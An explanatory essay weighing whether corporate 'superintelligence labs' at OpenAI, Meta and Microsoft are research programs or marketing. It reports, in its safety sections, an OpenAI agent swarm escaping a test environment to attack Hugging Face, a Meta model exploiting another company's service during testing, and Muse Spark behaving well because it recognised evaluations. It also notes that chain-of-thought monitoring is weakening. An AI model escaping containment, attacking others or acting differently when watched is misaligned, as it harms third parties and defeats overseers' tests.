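# Corporate "superintelligence labs": research programs or recruitment and investor marketing?

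## What the label means, and what OpenAI did with it first

A superintelligence lab is a company, or a unit of one, that has "superintelligence" in its name or declares it as its main aim. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built a research team around the idea in 2023. A year later a startup named itself Safe Superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta and Microsoft each used the word to name a new AI unit. Critics call the label hype meant to attract staff and capital, while company leaders say it describes their strategy. Many safety advocates believe the leaders and are alarmed, because they think the programs are dangerous.

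The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its standard meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. An AI that met this definition would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would only match human performance on them. Companies often use "superintelligence" to mean something narrower, while Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, set a higher bar than Bostrom by describing it as AI smarter than all humans combined.

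A superintelligence lab can be both a research program and a marketing effort. Work on frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence, requires scarce researchers and enormous computing power, so a name that attracts people and money also helps the research. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is both a technical plan and a job advertisement, describing methods for supervising AI and then appealing for applicants. Proof that a lab chose its name to attract recruits would therefore do little to settle whether its research is serious. Better evidence comes from what economists call a costly signal, an action that supports a claim because it would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. For example, a ten-year warranty is evidence of quality because a manufacturer whose machines break down after a year could not afford to offer it.

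### Four tests

A large budget doesn't show whether a company believes in superintelligence or only likes the word, because a data center built for superintelligence can also run chatbots and serve cloud customers. Commitments that require a sacrifice do separate the two, such as taking chips away from products, delaying a release, or giving a secret to competitors. A company that only likes the word should avoid these and prefer job titles and pledges too vague to break.

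A *distinct research agenda* is harder to fake. A company with a sincere program would work on problems that its next product does not require, and would pass up some work it could do well. If the name were only a label, the company would keep building the same chatbots and coding agents.

*Checkable output* means papers, code, models and proofs that outsiders can test, and dated predictions that can turn out wrong. A lab that was superintelligence-focused in name only would produce demonstrations and milestones that only the company can evaluate. A lack of published results doesn't show which kind of lab it is, since a sincere lab may also keep its results secret to protect a lead or to stop a dangerous method from spreading.

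The last test is *safety work in proportion to the stakes claimed*. A company that thinks it is building something able to wipe out humanity should put serious resources into preventing that, and should slow down when prevention lags. If "superintelligence" is only a label, we would expect safety work to be cut first when computing power runs short. But a company that fails this test may not believe its own claims, or it may believe them and be reckless, so skeptics and safety advocates can draw opposite conclusions from the same failure.

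### Superalignment, 2023–2024

OpenAI's first superintelligence team was set up to prevent the dangers such a system might pose. OpenAI announced the team, called Superalignment, on July 5, 2023, under Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend). OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might even cause human extinction, and that existing alignment methods would not scale to it. The main method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model toward the answers people rate highly, but people cannot reliably rate answers they cannot follow. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever said they had chosen superintelligence over AGI to stress "a much higher capability level".

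They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use vast computing power to scale up its work and align even smarter systems. This required using AI to help evaluate other AI, searching automatically for bad behavior and for problems inside a model's workings, and deliberately training some misaligned models to test whether the checks would catch them. OpenAI pledged the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. Leike called this "not a small amount" in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called it "a real and meaningful commitment", though he was deeply skeptical of the plan and could not see how it made the hard parts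 of the problem easier.

The team's main paper followed in December 2023. Nobody could yet test humans supervising a superhuman model, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a stand-in: a small model supervising a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally they trained the large model on correct answers instead, to find its ceiling. Their score, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the large model covers when it learns from the flawed labels:

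PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

As a hypothetical example, if the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 75% right and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as sentiment and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the median recovery was about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised that to nearly 80% by adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% with supervisors closer to their own size. In predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students recovered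 roughly 10%.

The last figure matters most because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a model of human preferences. OpenAI's researchers concluded that ordinary human supervision will probably not be enough for superhuman models. They also gave two reasons their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The large models had already read a great deal of human-level work during pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, so the supervisor only had to draw out existing abilities. A future model may also be far better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. Later theory points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived bounds on the student's error and found that the supervisor must itself generalize well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches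 its accuracy. Training the student too much on the supervisor's labels makes it overfit to them.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and soon cofounded Safe Superintelligence. Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Kahn then reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team's allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied publicly to Leike that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models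 under development over theories about future ones.

OpenAI may not have broken the letter of the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the total every year, or 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On that last reading, a small first-year budget did not break the pledge. OpenAI also said in the original announcement that it expected other teams to contribute, so it could in principle have counted their computing power too. But because outsiders could not tell when OpenAI failed to keep the pledge, it was not valuable as a signal.

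### From a danger to a company goal

By 2025 OpenAI's leaders were presenting superintelligence as the company's own aim. In January Altman wrote in his essay "Reflections" that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it to superintelligence. In June he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that OpenAI was, before anything else, a superintelligence research company.

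In October 2025, Altman announced two targets, which Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028, which OpenAI specifies as March. He announced them in a livestream on the day OpenAI completed its change into a public benefit corporation. Because that change opened new ways to raise capital, as Bellan noted, the livestream could serve as both a research plan and a pitch to investors.

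OpenAI met the first target, by its own definition and measurements. Its *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did.

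Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it and judged the result itself. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Both points are fair, but the definition requires only an assistant that works under direction, and the usage figures are consistent with that. The 2028 target is much more demanding. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

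### Mathematics and the perplexity scores

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). He argued that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposed that labs track this process with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 is about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

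Pachocki published OpenAI's internal scores. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures, and Yang (2026), in a Chinese-language report for DoNews, adds what he associated with each level:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | effective step-by-step reasoning |
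| below 0.8 | later models | major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a later model | solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | expected | new abilities for which no tests yet exist |

According to Yang's account of the essay, at about 0.76 OpenAI staff watched in their work chat as a model answered one question after another that researchers had pondered for years. Mathematics is good evidence here because a mathematician can check a proof without access to OpenAI's models. Pachocki (2026) had written in *An Alien Mind* in September that the company could make its models better at mathematics with more focus, but that it put automated AI research first.

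The scores are harder to check. OpenAI measures them on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so outsiders cannot repeat the test. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the disclosure but pointed to a larger gap, which is that a limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The scores barely moved in the almost three years between those models, although later stages of training and step-by-step reasoning brought great improvements. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company cuts text into tokens differently and trains on different data.

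### OpenAI under the four tests

OpenAI's record fits a real research program much better than a mere label, and its research agenda is the strongest evidence. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI put mathematics second, which is the kind of sacrifice a sincere program would make. The agenda has changed since 2023, however. The Superalignment team wanted an automated researcher to make superintelligence safe. OpenAI now wants one to advance AI in general, and says the researcher could also work on alignment. Pachocki's stated reason is that he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

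Its output also holds up well under scrutiny. Burns and colleagues released their code and reported their worst results beside their best, and anyone who can follow OpenAI's mathematical results can check them. Accepting the claims about the research intern and the perplexity scores requires much more trust in OpenAI.

OpenAI has done better at backing its commitments with sacrifices since its failed pledge of 2023. Kahn recounts that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In August, it added restrictions after early signs that its GPT-6 Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59.2% in a week, but OpenAI reported that work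 on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so it gave up less than the first figure suggests. Publishing the perplexity scores was a costly signal in the strict sense, since it showed competitors where OpenAI stands.

Safety is the weakest part of OpenAI's record. The company mainly catches misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki conceded that this is becoming less reliable. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet his strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that they are needed to defend against other AI. Kahn noticed that this reasoning is circular, and OpenAI has not fully resolved the problem.

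On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than lose human control over the future. They want every lab to show that it has adequate safeguards before it crosses each threshold, with perplexity as a shared measure. The statement proposes a measure but no number, unlike in 2023, when OpenAI offered a number with no agreed way to count it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) found nothing in the statement on where the first limit should lie, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

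## Meta Superintelligence Labs: the hiring, the dissent and the models

Meta founded its superintelligence lab after falling behind in AI, whereas OpenAI was already a leader when it set up its superintelligence team. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, then the latest in its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics widely panned it, and Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Critics also alleged that Meta had trained the model on test questions, which a former Meta AI executive denied in a post quoted in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026).

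That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, called Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang sent him a long memo two days later on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He advised hiring a few exceptional people and being willing to start from scratch. In June, Meta bought a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion, made Wang its first chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

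### What "personal superintelligence" means

Zuckerberg explained the lab's purpose in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He considered it an open question what people would use it for. Others in the industry, he wrote, wanted to direct it centrally toward automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on a dole. Meta, he wrote, would instead give everyone a superintelligence of their own to help them pursue their own goals. He expected people's main computing devices to be glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

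Zuckerberg gave no data on the self-improvement. Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* noted that the letter appeared hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, so investors were an obvious audience.

Bostrom defines superintelligence by level of ability. "Personal superintelligence" is mainly about who directs the AI and for what purpose, and Zuckerberg's letter set no threshold for a system to reach. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* defined personal superintelligence as "an assistant that can help anyone, anywhere" with what matters most to them. A good assistant could fit that description without outperforming the best humans at anything.

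Zuckerberg returned to the stronger meaning in August 2026 in a much longer letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He described superintelligence as "beyond human capacity" and warned that one self-improving AI might gain more effective computing power than everyone else combined. But his examples of what Meta was building included an agent that watches him exercise and plans recipes for baking with his daughter. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, called this a more domestic vision than that of the labs automating office work. Meta thus uses "superintelligence" for both a future system that would meet Bostrom's definition and an assistant it can offer now.

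### The pay packages

The lab first became famous for the pay it offered. *Here's How Meta's AI Superintelligence Effort Is Different* (Shibu, 2025) puts some offers above $200 million. But the contracts are private, and Meta has disputed some of the best-known figures.

In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was misrepresenting the offers. Bosworth said that Meta had made the offers for only a few senior positions and that they combined several kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta, publicly denied receiving such a bonus.

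The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if bonuses and Meta's share price were high enough. A Meta spokesperson called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025 on terms that are not public.

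Even the lower figures are strong evidence that Meta badly wanted these people. They are much weaker evidence that it wanted superintelligence, because Meta could profit from the same hires even if they only improved its assistant and advertising tools. A package of $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, reports that Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $237 billion a year at that pace. A researcher who raised that revenue by 0.03% would cover the cost of the package.

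Despite high pay, at least two recruits from OpenAI, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned there within weeks. In August 2025 Meta froze hiring in its AI division, calling the freeze basic organizational planning. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the division, including in FAIR, its long-standing fundamental research group, but spared the new group under Wang that trains its largest models. The layoffs are consistent with Wang's advice to rely on a small, exceptional staff, but a company pursuing a distant scientific goal would normally protect its fundamental research, not just the team building its next models. Recruitment later resumed. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported the arrival of Luke Metz, a former OpenAI researcher, in August 2026.

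### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun, the best-known member of FAIR, thought the new lab was pursuing the wrong technology. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and had been Meta's chief AI scientist for roughly 12 years. He argues that large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text, can be very useful but cannot become superintelligent. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) summarized his argument as a claim that language itself constrains them.

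LeCun often makes the point by comparing an LLM with a small child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large model. A person would need many thousands of years to read that much text. Yet the child understands things about objects, space and cause and effect that the model does not. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what an intelligent system needs to know about the world. He also argues that an LLM has no good way to plan, because it produces one token after another without predicting the effects of its actions.

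His alternative is a *world model*, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. An AI with a good world model could consider several actions, predict the result of each, and choose the one that brings it closest to its goal. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses each part of a video into a set of numbers that should keep what matters and drop the rest. The system then learns to use the numbers for the part it has seen to predict those for a missing or later part. This avoids predicting every pixel of a future video, which would be hopeless because much of the detail, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable.

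Meta was already pursuing this idea. In June 2025, the month it hired Wang, it published V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan simple tasks for robot arms, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, in laboratories that were not in its training data. Meta had a second, quite different approach to advanced AI, but gave priority to Wang's LLM team.

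LeCun left in November 2025 and sharply criticized Meta in a Financial Times interview published in January. He called Wang, who had become his boss, "young" and "inexperienced", though he granted that Wang learns fast, according to The Decoder. He also said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Zuckerberg afterward "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", LeCun said (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*). He predicted that many more people would leave. His broadest criticism was that LLMs "basically are a dead end when it comes to superintelligence" (eWEEK, *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss*).

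LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from his circle in late May 2026 proved a theoretical result about the target that JEPA learns to predict, but showed that current models remain brittle. In July, LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI Labs has yet to show that its approach can compete with LLMs at the tasks people use them for.

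LeCun's doubts about Meta's new leadership have held up less well than his doubts about its research direction. Within a year of his departure, the new team had produced models close to the best available. LLM developers can also partly answer his technical argument, since they now train models on images and video as well as text, and use reinforcement learning to teach them to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's solutions to long-open mathematical problems count against any claim that such models can only repeat what people have written. But mathematics is unusually well suited to written reasoning, and success there does not show that an LLM can learn how the physical world works. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually every domain, so LeCun could still be right to doubt that LLMs can reach it.

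### The Muse models

Meta released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Its technical post, *Introducing Muse Spark*, describes a "scaling ladder", in which each model tests the methods before Meta trains a larger one. From a series of small training runs, Meta estimated that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. During reinforcement learning, Meta also penalized the model for thinking too long. Muse Spark first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

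*Muse Spark* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company to which Meta gave early access, ranked the model fourth, with a score of 52 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of tests. The model's strengths matched Meta's intended uses. *Life After Llama* reports that it scored 86.4% on a test of understanding charts and 42.8% on a difficult set of health questions, ahead of leading rivals in Meta's own tests. However, it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, against 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta acknowledged that the model was behind in coding and long agentic tasks.

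Later releases closed most of the gap. The table compares each model's Artificial Analysis score at launch with the highest score by a rival.

| Release | Meta's model | Score | Leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
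| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis revises the index. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) puts the original Muse Spark at 43 on the version used in July, so the new model's 51 was an eight-point improvement. By September, Meta also had the cheapest model at that level, at $0.55 per task against $0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026), which notes that Muse Wonder Full also scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53.

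In September Meta launched an app, also called Muse, whose agent carries out personal tasks. According to Witman, the app became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. On October 12 Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, the first of the lab's models that it calls frontier-class. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) emphasizes the models' ability to remember a user's circumstances and to keep working through obstacles.

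These results mattered a great deal to Meta's finances. Wang said in October that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, repeatedly took him aside at a gathering of executives in late 2025, before the first model was ready. He said she told him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg recalled that at around the same time he discussed investing $100 billion or $200 billion and asked Wang whether he was sure.

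### Superintelligence research or product development?

Most of this work is competitive product development, and Meta has been fairly open about that. It described Muse Spark as "purpose-built for Meta's products", gave its assistant a shopping mode, and had more than 1,000 physicians help prepare training data because people often ask AI about their health. In the interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents". When Muse Spark 1.3 came out, Wang told Axios that its improvements would help with such agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

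Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full, at several levels of reasoning effort, on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. At a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the trend for the older Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. If that is right, bigger LLMs gain general ability as well as skill at the tasks their developers train them to do, although Meta chose both sets of tasks.

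How much this counts as progress toward superintelligence depends largely on whether LeCun is right that larger LLMs will never become superintelligent. If he is, Meta is building good products under a misleading name and has lost its most prominent advocate of an alternative. If he is wrong, a company could reach superintelligence by building better assistants, and there would be little difference between product development and superintelligence research.

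### Meta under the four tests

Meta has spent enormous sums, including capital expenditure that it expects to nearly double in 2026, but it has sacrificed little for superintelligence in particular. The talent, data centers and models all serve its products. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that, to remain competitive, labs must devote enough computing power to AI that improves itself, while reserving the "significant majority" for people's own goals. He gave no figure for Meta's share, so outsiders have even less to check than they did with OpenAI's 20% pledge. Li's warning shows that the financial risk was real, but she needed a good model, which could earn back the money without being superintelligent.

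Meta's case is weakest on having a **distinct research agenda**. It uses the same broad methods as its rivals, and its priorities follow from what its users do with AI. In March 2026 Meta created a separate applied AI unit. Kahn says many observers saw this as a way to keep product work going while Wang pursued longer-term research, but the models Wang's lab has released since then are also aimed at products. Zuckerberg cited self-improvement as the first sign that superintelligence was near, but Meta has published nothing comparable to OpenAI's figures on the share of its research done by AI.

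Meta does much better on **checkable output**. Developers can use its models, and Artificial Analysis has tested several of them independently, which is important after Llama 4. In August 2026 Meta also resumed releasing open models with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). However, Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data. The benchmarks also measure how Meta compares with other companies, and Meta has set no dated target for superintelligence that it could miss.

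**Safety work in proportion to the stakes.** Meta has a safety framework and tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. It also published an awkward finding about Muse Spark from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Muse Spark showed the highest rate of *evaluation awareness*, or recognizing that it was being tested, that Apollo had observed in any model. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested, so good behavior in tests may not predict its behavior in ordinary use. In a follow-up, Meta found early evidence that this awareness affected behavior in a small subset of alignment tests, none of which involved hazardous abilities, and decided that this was no reason to delay the release.

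In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that Irregular, the firm running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a secure environment or done anything sophisticated. In his letter a few days later, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each model met them. Their oversight could restrain him, but he controls the company, so it is unclear how firmly they could resist him.

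Zuckerberg's theory of alignment is harder to defend. He rejects aligning one superintelligence with everyone's values, because people's values conflict. He would instead give everyone an agent aligned with their goals and rely on the agents to check one another. He also argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinize them, Meta will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But people can only scrutinize what they understand. This problem motivated OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, and adding more users does not remove it. Zuckerberg accepts that AI might escape human control and put humanity in peril, yet his plan for self-improving AI is to watch its objectives carefully and have labs "coordinate and adjust" if it shows signs of harmful behavior.

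## Microsoft's superintelligence team and Safe Superintelligence

Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) both use the word "superintelligence", but their businesses are nearly opposite. Microsoft sells AI through Office, Windows and its cloud service, and it announced at least 14 models in 2026. SSI, which Ilya Sutskever cofounded after leaving OpenAI, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it has not yet released anything.

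### Microsoft's new contract with OpenAI

Microsoft long depended on OpenAI for its best models. It invested billions of dollars in the company and used the models in its Copilot assistant. But their contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and limited how much computing power it could use to train a model. The two companies replaced those terms on October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. The new agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners and to keep its access to OpenAI's models through 2032.

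Nine days later Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a cofounder of DeepMind, announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. The work had begun before Microsoft gave it this name. systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* dates MAI-1-preview, Microsoft's first language model developed entirely in-house, to August 2025. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Humanist superintelligence

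In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined superintelligence much as Bostrom does, but said Microsoft would instead build *humanist superintelligence*, meaning very capable systems that mostly specialize in one field, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. He has called superintelligence without such limits an "anti-goal".

Suleyman's main reason is that nobody knows how to control a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Developers would have to contain it (secure and control it) and align it, and they could never stop doing either because the system would keep changing. Every other company and government with such a system would have to succeed too. He wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer. He expects specialized systems to be easier to contain and align, but he admitted that developers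 who accept fewer limits may move faster.

His main example is medicine. He cited MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors managed about 20% at most and ordered more expensive tests. MAI-DxO starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis. A language model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and looking for evidence against the leading theory. The human doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which put them at a disadvantage. The system's best score also depended on OpenAI's o3 model.

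Even if a fairer comparison confirmed the gap, MAI-DxO would be superhuman at only one kind of task. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades without being considered superintelligent. Humanist superintelligence therefore falls short of both the standard definition and Suleyman's own. But Suleyman also promised everyone an AI companion to help with learning, work and daily life, which would need broad abilities. He did not explain how Microsoft would enforce limits on autonomy in such a system.

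Like OpenAI's Superalignment announcement, the essay ends with a recruitment appeal, which mentions products that reach billions of people and a new cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips.

### The MAI models

Microsoft's first releases under the new label, in April 2026, were small models. In June it announced seven more, for images, transcription, speech, reasoning and coding. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the keynote transcript, presents them as steps toward humanist superintelligence but is mostly about price, speed and use in products such as PowerPoint and Teams. The closest link to Suleyman's essay was a partnership with the Mayo Clinic to develop a health care model.

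The most ambitious of the seven was MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model. It scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes the larger project as a "hill-climbing machine", a development process that can keep improving Microsoft's current model. During reinforcement learning, performance rose log-linearly for a long time, meaning that each doubling of effort produced about the same gain.

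The report also let outsiders check a selling point from Microsoft's keynote, which had promised customers "clean and commercially licenced" training data. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found that Microsoft had trained the model on a crawl of the public web, and concluded that it had the same licensing problems as other major LLMs.

By August, Ali Farhadi, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, was leading the superintelligence team. In an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), he described the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency. That would be a sensible goal for Microsoft even if superintelligence were impossible, because a company that relies on one supplier for its most important technology is in a weak position.

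The November releases were even more openly commercial. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. If these figures are accurate, they are impressive and useful to customers, but they describe cheaper versions of abilities that rivals already offer.

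### How large was MAI-Base-2?

The best evidence that Microsoft is doing frontier research is MAI-Base-2, a model that Microsoft AI (2026) announced on October 15, when it had been pre-trained but not yet turned into a product. According to a Chinese-language report by ifeng (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only 80 billion of them for any one token.

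A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Two of these go to predicting the next token, and the other four go to working out how to adjust the parameters. If Microsoft used about 50 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × (80 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The reported hardware could have done this much computation with capacity to spare. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the run took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 5.3 × 10^10 GPU-seconds. Each GPU would therefore have averaged 4.6 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 18% of Nvidia's rated maximum of about 2.5 × 10^15 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large training runs often reach 30% to 50%. Interruptions, communication between chips and work that the rule of thumb ignores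 could account for much of the difference.

Microsoft is scaling up quickly. Its previous base model, MAI-Base-1, had 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, according to Lockwood. By the same rule, that comes to 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter as many.

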